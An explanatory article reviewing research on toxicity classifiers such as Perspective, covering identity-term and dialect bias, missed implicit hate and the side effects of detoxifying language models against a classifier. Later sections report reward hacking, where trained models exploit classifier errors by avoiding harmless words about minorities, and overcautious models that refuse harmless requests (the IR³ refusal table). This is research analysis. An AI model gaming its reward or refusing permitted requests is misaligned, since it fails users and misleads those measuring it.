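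Toxicity scores can agree much less with human ratings when researchers use them to measure a related concept. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's scores matched human ratings of political incivility with an F1 of at most 0.33, whatever the threshold. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective also becomes less reliable after a language model is detoxified, when most of the remaining high-scoring texts are false positives.

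### Harmless text with a high score

Soon after Perspective launched in 2017, users noticed that it gave high scores to plain statements of identity. Fortune (2017) reported that the technology site Engadget got a score of 87% for "I am a gay black woman". A Jigsaw presentation published by Data Council gives the example of a naively trained model that scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82.

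Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to Jigsaw's training data. They worked with a model trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments that gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test data 9.6% of comments were toxic, and if the training data was similar, Bayes' rule gives

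P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

More than half of the comments containing the word were toxic, so the model learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity. This can happen even if every label is correct. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that Jigsaw had already checked its labels for accuracy and found the imbalance only in a second audit, after users complained.

Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that comments with words such as "gay" would be toxic no more often than other comments of the same length. They then tested the model on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a [group]" and "I hate all [group]", and measured bias as

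Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

where FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the model calls toxic and FPRₜ is the share for sentences containing identity word t. The total fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages raised it by 5%, so the choice of passages mattered. The model did as well as before on ordinary comments.

This fix reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and it depends on a list of 51 identity words that Jigsaw's researchers chose by hand. Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce the bias further and tested its multilingual model for bias in several languages.

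A 2025 audit, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues), suggests that these efforts helped. It tested Perspective and four other commercial services with about five million queries. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of ToxiGen's harmless statements about minorities, the lowest rate of the five, but it also flagged few of the hateful ones. The researchers then read a sample of each service's false positives. Neutral sentences that merely mentioned a group made up 6% of Perspective's sample and 15% to 27% of the other services' samples.

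But the bias had not disappeared. In another test, the researchers replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. All five services gave higher scores to the versions with words for LGBTQ people. The average effect was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+".

Classifiers also tend to overrate the toxicity of African-American English. Gehman and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues as evidence, and Hartmann and colleagues list the bias among Perspective's known faults. This bias is hard to correct. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes Allen Institute research in which models still flagged text by Black writers too often after the best available corrections. In the 2025 audit, dialect accounted for about 5% of Perspective's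 sampled false positives, though that share depends on how much dialect the test data contained. Gehman and colleagues found a similar racial bias whichever language model they tested, so it probably did not affect their comparison of models.

Some harmless texts contain the same words as an attack. Members of a group may reclaim a slur by using it among themselves to express solidarity. Counterspeech, which answers or condemns hateful language, often quotes it. HateCheck, a set of short test sentences by Röttger and colleagues, includes both. According to the 2025 audit's summary of that work, Perspective had fewer problems than the academic models tested, but it still performed poorly on reclaimed slurs, counterspeech and negation (as in "no one should hate them").

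In the audit's sample, 23% of Perspective's false positives involved slurs and 9% were counterspeech. The researchers classed none as reclaimed slurs, so HateCheck is the better evidence for that error. They also judged 13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful, meaning the data sets had mislabelled them.

Most of these errors are hard to avoid when a classifier scores a text without its context. "They should all be put down" is unremarkable in an article about infected cattle but appalling in one about refugees. In the RealToxicityPrompts test, the subject may appear only in the prompt, so if researchers score the continuation alone, the sentence gets the same score in both cases.

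### Hateful text with a low score

Perspective is much worse at detecting hostility expressed without insults or slurs. The 2025 audit compared the services on four data sets, each about half hateful or toxic and half harmless. The table compares Perspective with Amazon Comprehend, one of the two most consistent services.

| Data set | Kind of text | Perspective: harmless text flagged | Perspective: hateful text missed | Amazon: harmless text flagged | Amazon: hateful text missed |
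|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | long, mostly explicit | 3.3% | 20.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| HateXplain | short, explicit | 42.3% | 20.6% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| SBIC | implicit, written by people | 21.8% | 55.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| ToxiGen | implicit, machine-written | 1.2% | 75.4% | 7.2% | 51.9% |

According to one ToxiGen statement, people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin. The statement is plainly racist, but it contains no slur and names no group. In a sample of hateful texts that Perspective missed, researchers attributed 24% of the errors to implicit meaning and 8% to positive words such as "lucky", "protect" and "greatest", which lowered the scores of hateful sentences.

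Part of the problem is the threshold. Perspective's AUROC on ToxiGen was 0.829, higher than Amazon's 0.792, although Amazon missed fewer hateful statements. Perspective therefore ranked most hateful statements above harmless ones but gave both low scores. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful statements but also flagged more harmless ones.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Perspective, which Jigsaw built to detect rudeness. Under Jigsaw's definition, a polite racist statement may not count as toxic, while a rude post in HateXplain may count as toxic without being hateful. The test on Civil Comments, where Perspective did well, instead favours it, because Jigsaw released labels for that data set. Hartmann and colleagues point out that agreement with such labels mainly shows that a classifier follows Jigsaw's labelling rules.

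Even the Civil Comments error rates would be a problem where toxicity is rare. In a collection with 2% toxic texts, two thirds of the texts Perspective flagged would be harmless. It would correctly flag 79.1% of the toxic texts, or 1.6% of the collection, and wrongly flag 3.3% of the harmless ones, or 3.2% of the collection.

Because classifiers miss some hostility, a low toxicity score is weak evidence that a language model's output is harmless. For example, the toxic fractions that Zhang, Jiang and Zou measured on ToxiGen prompts could be considerably too low if the models' responses were often as indirect as the prompts.

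People can also lower a text's score on purpose by changing its spelling or wording.

### Errors in other languages

Perspective's scores are not comparable between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. This example is a single word, tested before the multilingual model of 2022, but that model's results were also uneven. In Jigsaw's own evaluation, where 1 is perfect, the smaller of the model's two versions scored 0.977 on English comments and 0.794 on Indonesian ones.

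With German, the error is in the opposite direction, and scores are too high. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and English translations of the same tweets. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. A platform that removed everything scoring above 0.7 would delete about ten times as many of the German tweets as of their translations.

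To check whether the translation software had toned the tweets down, the researchers put Italian tweets through it, and the scores hardly changed. When they translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, so ruder German tweets don't explain the difference.

More than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries also matched one of ten values to eight decimal places. No other language in the study showed this pattern. It suggests a technical fault in the model, but Nogara and colleagues could not find the cause without seeing inside it. Neither umlauts nor particular words explained the pattern.

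They also report that the gap between German and English scores was largest for tweets with high German scores, with a correlation of 0.9. This is weaker evidence, because the gap is the German score minus the English one, so it will rise with the German score almost automatically if most English scores are close to zero.

### Why annotators disagree

In Vidgen and colleagues' study, five annotators read the same 1,000 tweets with the same definition, and one flagged more than eight times as many as another. Their agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, was 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the short definition, which left much open to interpretation. All five annotators were university-educated Europeans aged 18 to 30, so a more varied group might have disagreed even more.

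People disagree about what is toxic partly because their experiences differ. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ people, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely to call a comment toxic. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a single classifier for everyone can't reflect these differences.

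Averaging labels hides differences between groups of raters. Suppose ten people rate two comments, and three of the ten call each comment toxic. The three who call the first comment toxic have nothing obvious in common. The second comment mocks gay people, and the three who call it toxic are the only gay raters. Both comments get a label of 0.3 and count as non-toxic at the usual threshold, although all the gay raters found the second one toxic. Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues (2022) object to merging labels for this reason, since it assumes one correct answer.

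An average of ten ratings is also imprecise. If exactly half of all possible raters would call a comment toxic, ten chosen at random will produce seven or more "toxic" votes about 17% of the time. A large training set evens out these random errors, but not a bias that most raters share.

Jigsaw made some of the disagreement between raters visible by releasing the individual ratings for its Civil Comments data set. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw thought weighting raters by expertise or background might improve accuracy, but left that to later research. But Jigsaw did not document who Perspective's raters were, so outsiders can't tell whether their backgrounds caused the errors with dialect. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to return a score that reflects how much people agree, instead of how confident the model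 is.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a language model instead of Perspective to judge toxicity. In early 2023, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins had already compared Perspective with a simple GPT-3 prompt in *Critical Perspectives*, which introduced a set of toxic texts that earlier tests had missed. They found serious weaknesses in Perspective across several kinds of toxicity.

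The clearest recent figures come from the ToxiGen labelling test that Zhang, Jiang and Zou ran on small language models. The top two rows of this table repeat the commercial services' results from the 2025 audit.

| Judge | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 46.4% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 19.5% | 0% |
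| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.1% | 0% |

The language models missed few or no hateful statements, while Perspective missed three quarters. The two studies used different samples of ToxiGen, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

The column for harmless statements is also a rough test of bias, because ToxiGen's harmless statements are about minorities too. Llama 2 flagged nearly half of them, an error much like Perspective's with "I am a gay man". The more recent models in the table flagged far fewer of them, but Zhang, Jiang and Zou give no separate results for each minority, so a model with a low overall rate could still be biased against one group. If 2% of the statements in a collection were hateful, only about 4% of those Llama 2 flagged would be hateful, compared with about 65% for Llama 3.1.

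Llama 3.1's almost perfect result probably overstates its ability, because ToxiGen has been public since 2022 and the newer models may have seen its statements in training. Llama 3.2 3B's much weaker result on real tweets is another reason for caution.

The 2026 survey by Dan and colleagues concludes that language models judge new kinds of text well, but that their confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy and that they can misjudge what is offensive in other cultures. The models' poor agreement with people in the multilingual *RTP-LX* test is consistent with this. Language models can also be used to train smaller, cheaper classifiers, but a study that Jigsaw lists among its own research found that classifiers trained this way are often more biased about identity.

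The table covers only small models from 2023 and 2024. A fair test of current models would need new texts, rated by people from the groups concerned.

Researchers can also give a language model judge information that Perspective did not use, such as the prompt, who is speaking and a precise definition of toxicity. The definition then depends on whoever writes the instructions, so Hartmann and colleagues ask researchers to publish the instructions and the model's settings. Without them, readers can't tell whether two studies that used the same judge measured the same thing.

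## What happens when a language model is trained against the classifier

A toxicity classifier's mistakes matter more once developers use its score as a target. As toxic text becomes rarer, false positives make up more of what the classifier flags. The language model also learns to avoid harmless words and topics that the classifier scores as too toxic, because avoiding them lowers the score too.

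### Why false positives take over

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If q is the share of texts that are toxic, the share of flagged texts that are false positives is

0.02 × (1 − q) / (0.02 × (1 − q) + 0.80 × q)

| Toxic texts in 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | False positives among flagged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 160 | 9% |
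| 100 | 80 | 198 | 71% |
| 10 | 8 | 200 | 96% |

The classifier has the same error rates in every row. If developers cut the number of toxic texts from 100 to 10, the number of flagged texts would fall only from 278 to 208. After that, they could lower the count much further only by changing harmless text.

### What a lower score rewards

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if fully optimized, multiplies each continuation's original probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The 2025 audit of five commercial classifiers found that replacing the word for a majority group with "gay" raised a sentence's toxicity score by 0.24 on average. If the reward is 1 minus the toxicity score, this replacement lowers the reward by 0.24. With β = 0.1, full optimization would divide the probability of the "gay" version relative to the majority version by about 11 (e²·⁴).

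Both sentences may be harmless, but training uses only the score, so it favors the version without "gay" just as it would favor a polite sentence over a slightly rude one. Filtering and steering can have a similar effect, and the main experiments on these side effects used those methods instead of reinforcement learning.

### Human ratings of detoxified models

Welbl and colleagues looked for both effects in a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4. They trained new versions of it after removing every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They also filtered the output with a different classifier, based on Google's language model BERT. They sampled up to four continuations, stopping at the first that scored below 0.01, and kept the lowest-scoring one if none scored that low. Their third method was PPLM, which steers the model as it writes.

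For each combination of methods, people rated 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens. At least three raters from a pool of 49 read each continuation with its prompt and judged whether it added to the prompt's toxicity. Detoxified models rarely produce text with high toxicity scores, so the researchers included more of it in the sample and weighted the ratings to correct for this.

The table shows results from the automatic test, which used 20-token continuations, and from the human ratings. A rank correlation of 1 means the classifier and the raters put the texts in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

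| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Correlation of Perspective with raters | Correlation of BERT classifier with raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Filtered training data (0.05) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Filtered output | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Filtered training data and output | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
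| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Human raters also judged that the methods reduced toxicity, and they mostly gave lower toxicity ratings to methods with lower average Perspective scores. Perspective was therefore a reasonable guide to which method worked better overall.

Perspective was a poor guide to whether an individual high-scoring text was toxic. Among continuations that it scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic than expected from the scores, and the gap grew as the researchers applied stronger methods or combined several. After the strongest interventions, most of these continuations were false positives. This would happen even if the models had learned nothing about the classifier's weaknesses, because toxic text had become so rare. The evidence is most limited for the combination of all three methods, where only three of the rated texts came from the highest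 score range.

Perspective's agreement with the raters dropped sharply after filtering but rose with PPLM alone. Some of the disagreement may also come from context, since the raters judged each continuation in light of its prompt. Their instructions gave the example of "nice houses", which is harmless by itself but toxic as the ending of "Poor people don't deserve to live in".

Many of the false positives mentioned minorities. In the original model's output, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations and 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5. In the output of the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, it appeared in 30.2% of those scoring above 0.5. The share for "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

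The share of flagged continuations containing "gay" could have risen even if the filtered model wrote about gay people no more often. Suppose the original model produced 1,000 flagged continuations, of which 41 contained "gay". If filtering left those 41 but removed 90% of the others, the word's share would rise to 30%. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 randomly chosen flagged continuations and judged 34% to be toxic, 32% to be false positives and the rest unclear.

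### How much ordinary language the model loses

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the filtered models predicted existing text, using the loss, which is the average of −log P over the tokens, or the logarithm of perplexity. The table gives the loss separately for documents that Perspective scored below 0.1 and those it scored at 0.5 or higher. LAMBADA tests how well a model uses a long passage to predict its last word.

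| Training data | Documents kept | Loss, least toxic documents | Loss, most toxic documents | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, unfiltered | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
| C4, unfiltered, smaller model | 100% | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

Detoxification is partly meant to raise the loss on toxic documents. The drawback is that the loss on harmless documents rises too. That increase was small with the mildest filter, but it was 0.17 with the strictest, which made perplexity about 19% higher. Over all of C4, the model with the strictest filter predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, it did worse than the smaller model.

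The raters found the output of every detoxified model about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the original model's, with differences of at most four percentage points. A classifier trained on the strictly filtered model's hidden states was slightly worse at detecting toxicity than one trained on the original's, with an F1 of 0.73 compared with 0.78. This could weaken methods in which a model has to recognize its own toxic text.

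Even the mildest threshold, 0.2, is far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for moderating comments. Low thresholds remove many documents whose Perspective scores are uncertain. The researchers point out that Jigsaw's work on reducing bias also concentrated on higher scores, so it may not have helped at these thresholds.

Filtering raised the model's loss more on text about some groups than others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the original model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. On sentences about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds, filtering raised the loss least for European Americans and most for Hispanic Americans, although the original model had predicted the sentences about Hispanic Americans best.

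Filtering also widened the gap between dialects. The original model already predicted tweets in African-American English worse than tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the variety more typical of white Americans. The losses were 5.53 and 4.77, respectively. Only 0.07% of C4's documents are in African-American English, so the model had little of it to learn from even before filtering. Perspective gave 27.9% of the tweets in African-American English a score above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in white-aligned English.

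### A dialect gap that people did not see

Welbl and colleagues then used both sets of tweets as prompts. Perspective scored the continuations of tweets in African-American English as toxic more often, but human raters found no clear difference.

| Model | Measure | African-American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | toxicity probability (Perspective) | 0.72 | 0.59 |
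| Strictly filtered | toxicity probability (Perspective) | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Original | average human rating | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictly filtered | average human rating | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective's bias against the dialect could explain this, but the human test was too small to tell. It used 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. For the original model, the standard errors were 0.04 and 0.02, so the true difference between the dialects could be about 0.09 higher or lower than the observed one. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that 5.0% and 3.5% of individual continuations were toxic. A test of this size would almost certainly miss a gap of 1.5 percentage points.

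### Why a small loss can hide a large bias

The loss can also make a biased filter look harmless. Suppose a filter accepts each text with a probability of at least ε. After filtering, a text's probability is its original probability times its chance of acceptance, divided by the overall acceptance rate. That rate is at most 1, so the text keeps at least a fraction ε of its original probability. For a text of n tokens, Welbl and colleagues show that

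increase in loss per token ≤ −(1/n) × log ε

A filter that rejected 99 of every 100 texts mentioning a woman would leave output that hardly ever mentions women, but it would raise the loss on a 50-token text by at most log(100) / 50, or about 0.09 per token. When Welbl and colleagues filtered output by choosing the best of several samples, the loss rose by 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. They warn that such small, similar increases do not show that the method treats the groups equally.

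### Xu and colleagues on steering and dialect

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same kind of harm with GPT-2 Medium. They tested four methods: PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic text (DAPT), and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations. All four relied on comments that people had labelled for toxicity.

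The researchers measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English and on versions of the same tweets in African-American English. The paired tweets had the same meaning, so topic could not explain a difference in perplexity between them. The researchers also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mentioned minorities. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on those mentioning minorities.

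Xu and colleagues varied the strength of GeDi's steering. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. At the strongest setting they tested, which was extreme, it was almost 400 times as high. GeDi's default strength made perplexity nearly infinite, and they used a much lower one for their main comparison.

They also asked crowdworkers to compare each method's continuations with GPT-2's, using the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts. Three people judged each pair. All the detoxified versions were less toxic than GPT-2, but people usually found the text worse in other ways. More than 80% judged GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic, and every method except DAPT produced less fluent text. Quality was consistently lower for prompts in African-American English. People judged GeDi's continuations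 more relevant than GPT-2's only half as often for these prompts as for those in white-aligned English.

Xu and colleagues blame the training labels. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English may mistake it for rudeness, and words for minorities appear disproportionately often in toxic comments, an imbalance that Dixon and colleagues also found in Jigsaw's data. But Xu and colleagues did not repeat their tests with corrected labels. They also acknowledge that some of the decline in quality probably comes from detoxifying a model with comments but testing it on tweets.

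Both 2021 studies used small base models, so these effects could be much larger or smaller in current systems. The risk remains wherever developers filter data or train models with a classifier that has similar biases. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of African-American English might have to change how they write to get useful answers. They also cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

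### When one classifier sets the target and grades the result

Grading is circular when the classifier that supplies the training labels or the reward also scores the finished model. Quark used Perspective for both training and scoring. Gehman and colleagues had also used Perspective to build the test, RealToxicityPrompts.

A toxicity score can be written as

score = t + e

where t is the share of people who would call the text toxic and e is the classifier's error. Suppose the average score falls from 0.30 to 0.10 after training. If half of this comes from fewer insults and half from avoiding harmless words that the classifier overrates, t has fallen by only 0.10. The same classifier still reports an improvement of 0.20. A second classifier whose errors had nothing to do with those of the one used in training would report about 0.10.

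Welbl and colleagues found that average Perspective scores and human ratings fell together. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that once Perspective became the measure, "it ceased to function as one", which is too strong as a description of the human evaluations.

Using another classifier does not necessarily solve the problem. When Suau and colleagues tested AurA, their method for turning down neurons that respond to toxicity, they replaced Perspective with an open classifier. Of seven alternatives, they chose the one that agreed best with Perspective, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier flagged 41.2% of the texts in that comparison and Perspective flagged 55.7%, so this kappa means they agreed on about 83% of the texts.

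High agreement makes new results easier to compare with old ones, but it also makes shared errors more likely. The replacement was trained on data that Jigsaw published between 2018 and 2020, and Suau and colleagues also used Jigsaw's comments to find AurA's neurons. Human ratings were therefore an important check.

### Human evaluations that favor detoxified models

Suau and colleagues gave seven models 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts each and generated continuations with and without AurA. Five people from a pool of 108 compared each pair. Averaged over the seven models, they judged the continuation with AurA less toxic in 35% of cases and the one without it less toxic in 14%, and saw no difference in 51%.

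| Model | AurA less toxic | Original less toxic | AurA more coherent | Original more coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 28% | 23% | 29% | 30% |
| MPT-7B | 36% | 12% | 15% | 34% |
| MPT-30B | 31% | 13% | 16% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 12% | 10% | 39% |
| Falcon-7B | 44% | 10% | 8% | 23% |
| Falcon-40B | 34% | 15% | 14% | 28% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37% | 10% | 7% | 50% |

Suau and colleagues describe AurA's text as about half as toxic, but the raters only said which text was more toxic, not by how much. The paper also marks all seven toxicity results as statistically significant. The test was whether the three possible answers (AurA, the original or no difference) were equally common, so a large number of ties alone can produce a significant result. Without the ties, AurA's advantage is clear for six of the models. For GPT2-XL, the split of 28 to 23 could easily be chance.

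The improvement came with some loss of coherence, especially on Llama 2 7B, where raters found the original more coherent half the time. Suau and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and on toxic comments, but not separately on harmless text about minorities or in dialect, so AurA might have the same side effects as the methods tested in 2021.

Other human evaluations also found lower toxicity. People judged Quark's continuations less toxic than GPT-2's three times as often as they judged them more toxic, and crowdworkers rated all four of Xu and colleagues' detoxified versions less toxic. Wang and colleagues' evaluation of CausalDetox had the same result, but it is weaker evidence because its only raters were two of the paper's authors, although they did not know which method had produced each text.

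These results would be hard to explain if detoxified models had only learned to exploit a classifier. The reduction in toxicity is at least partly real, but grading a model with the same classifier it was trained against can exaggerate the reduction and miss the side effects.

### Separate graders and human ratings

The simplest remedy for circular grading is to train against one classifier and test with another. The two need to make different mistakes, and the one used for testing must be accurate. In Welbl and colleagues' experiments, the BERT classifier agreed with human raters more closely than Perspective did in seven of the eight settings. Even on output that the BERT classifier had been used to filter, its correlation with the raters was 0.62, compared with 0.35 for Perspective. The filter chose from only four samples, so it may have had little chance to exploit the classifier's errors.

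*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes a stricter way to separate training from testing. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. The researchers train the language model against some probes and hold out two others for testing. If the training probes no longer detect toxicity but the held-out probes do, the model has probably learned to evade the training probes. The researchers also train two new probes on the finished model to check whether its hidden states still contain information about toxicity.

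Human ratings avoid a classifier's errors but have their own limits. Welbl and colleagues found that their raters agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rating instructions didn't make clear how to treat sarcasm, quoted insults, discriminatory political opinions, or rudeness towards groups such as Nazis. The work can also be distressing. Counting each rater's most negative answer, 62% said it affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.

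*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) recommends reporting human preferences separately from both automatic scores and the choices of language model judges. It also recommends checking lightly edited texts for remaining harm and heavily edited ones for unnecessary changes, since a better toxicity score can hide both problems.

### What a KL penalty can do

The KL penalty keeps a model close to its original version whether or not the classifier is correct, so it limits both the damage from the classifier's errors and the intended effect of training. In the example with the word "gay", raising β from 0.1 to 1 would reduce the unfair penalty from a factor of 11 to about 1.3. The same change would reduce the preference for a text scoring 0.15 over one scoring 0.85 from a factor of about 1,100 to 2.

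*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a simplified type of model, training with the penalty is equivalent to learning two tasks at once, the original task and the one set by the reward. This explains why the penalty protects a model's existing abilities, but it gives no reason to expect the penalty to correct a faulty reward.

Measurements with a harmlessness reward fit this account. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to refuse too many requests. Refusing is an easy way to get a high harmlessness score, much as avoiding words for minorities is an easy way to get a low toxicity score. The researchers counted how often the models refused clearly harmless requests, which they should rarely do, and harmful ones, which they should often do.

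| Training method | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| PPO with a cap on the reward | 19.5% | 89.2% |
| InfoRM, an earlier remedy | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| IR³, penalizing suspect features | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The KL penalty prevented about a fifth of the unnecessary refusals, but the model also refused slightly fewer harmful requests. In another experiment, the reward used in training exceeded a separate reward, which stood for true quality, by 1.86 without the penalty and 1.42 with it. The penalty also raised true quality from 3.52 to 3.78, but most of the over-optimization remained.

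### Several reward models

Developers can also combine several classifiers and require the model to satisfy all of them. How well this works depends on whether the classifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each flag 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones, and a text counts as toxic only if both flag it. If 1% of texts are toxic and the classifiers' errors are independent, false positives fall from 71% of flagged texts to 6%, but the pair catches only 64% of toxic texts.

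If the second classifier also flags half of the harmless texts that the first one flags, false positives make up 61% of the texts flagged by both, hardly better than with one classifier. Many open toxicity classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's data, so they may well make the same errors.

Beigi and colleagues mention combined reward models only briefly, noting that they can require a lot of computation for large language models. They cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who state in its title that such combinations "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward hacking means raising a reward by exploiting its flaws.

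### Calibrated rewards

Balashankar and colleagues replace the raw reward with a rank. For each prompt, they sample 100 answers from the original model and calculate the share that a new answer beats, counting a tie as half a win. An answer that beats 80 of them and ties with none gets a calibrated reward of 0.8, whatever its raw reward. An answer that beats all 100 gets the maximum of 1, so raising its raw reward further has no effect on its calibrated reward.

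To test whether calibration makes rewards harder to exploit, the researchers added a misleading clue to data about harmless answers. They put "Sorry, I can't help you with that" at the start of the better answers in the training data, but at the start of the worse ones in the test data. The calibrated reward models remained more accurate than the uncalibrated ones, which suggests that they relied less on the phrase.

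It is unclear why calibration had this effect, because the paper proves that calibration never reverses the order of two answers to the same prompt. If the raw reward wrongly scores the answer with the planted phrase higher, the calibrated reward can at best score the two equally. For the same reason, calibration would not correct a toxicity classifier that ranks a harmless sentence about gay people below a similar sentence about straight people.

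Calibration could make the problem worse for harmless prompts. Suppose nearly all continuations of a prompt have toxicity scores between 0.01 and 0.06, and two score 0.02 and 0.05. Their raw rewards differ by only 0.03, so with β = 0.1 the ideal model would favor the lower-scoring one by a factor of 1.35. If calibration replaces those rewards with ranks of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor becomes e⁸, or about 3,000. A meaningless difference in scores would then strongly affect what the model writes. Developers could reduce this effect by raising β or by leaving prompts with uniformly low scores uncalibrated.

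Balashankar and colleagues also judged the results with a larger model than the one that supplied the reward. The judge matched human preferences about harmlessness 77% of the time, which they say is about as often as people agree with each other. But both models belonged to Google's PaLM 2 family and were trained on the same human preference datasets, so they may have shared some errors.

### Removing the features that training exploits

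The method that did best in the harmlessness experiment tries to find out what the model has learned to exploit. Beigi and colleagues compare a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning and train a network to infer a reward that would explain the change. They then split this reward into separate features and look for those that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of reward hacking. In further training, they use

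new reward = R_clean − η × R_hack

where R_hack is the contribution of the suspect features, R_clean is the rest of the inferred reward and η sets the strength of the penalty. In the overcautious models, they found 19 suspect features, which corresponded to standard refusals, hedging and mentions of safety.

The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the problem, so developers must already know what to look for. Audits of toxicity classifiers provide many examples of harmless text with high scores. But a model that exploits this error leaves out certain words, which is harder to find than the phrases an overcautious model adds. Detecting the omissions would require comparing how often the model mentions particular groups or uses a dialect before and after training.

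## How changes to Perspective, and its closure, affect published results

Jigsaw repeatedly retrained Perspective while researchers were relying on it, so the same text could get a different toxicity score from one year to the next. Users could not go back to an older version, and Jigsaw did not announce every update. Once the service closes at the end of 2026, researchers will no longer be able to rescore old texts to check for such changes.

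### The same prompts, scored again

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of these updates. In February 2023 they rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective and compared the new scores with those Gehman and colleagues published in 2020.

| | Published in 2020 | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
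| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average score, prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score, human continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%. (The paper's text gives 49%, which doesn't match its own counts.) About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

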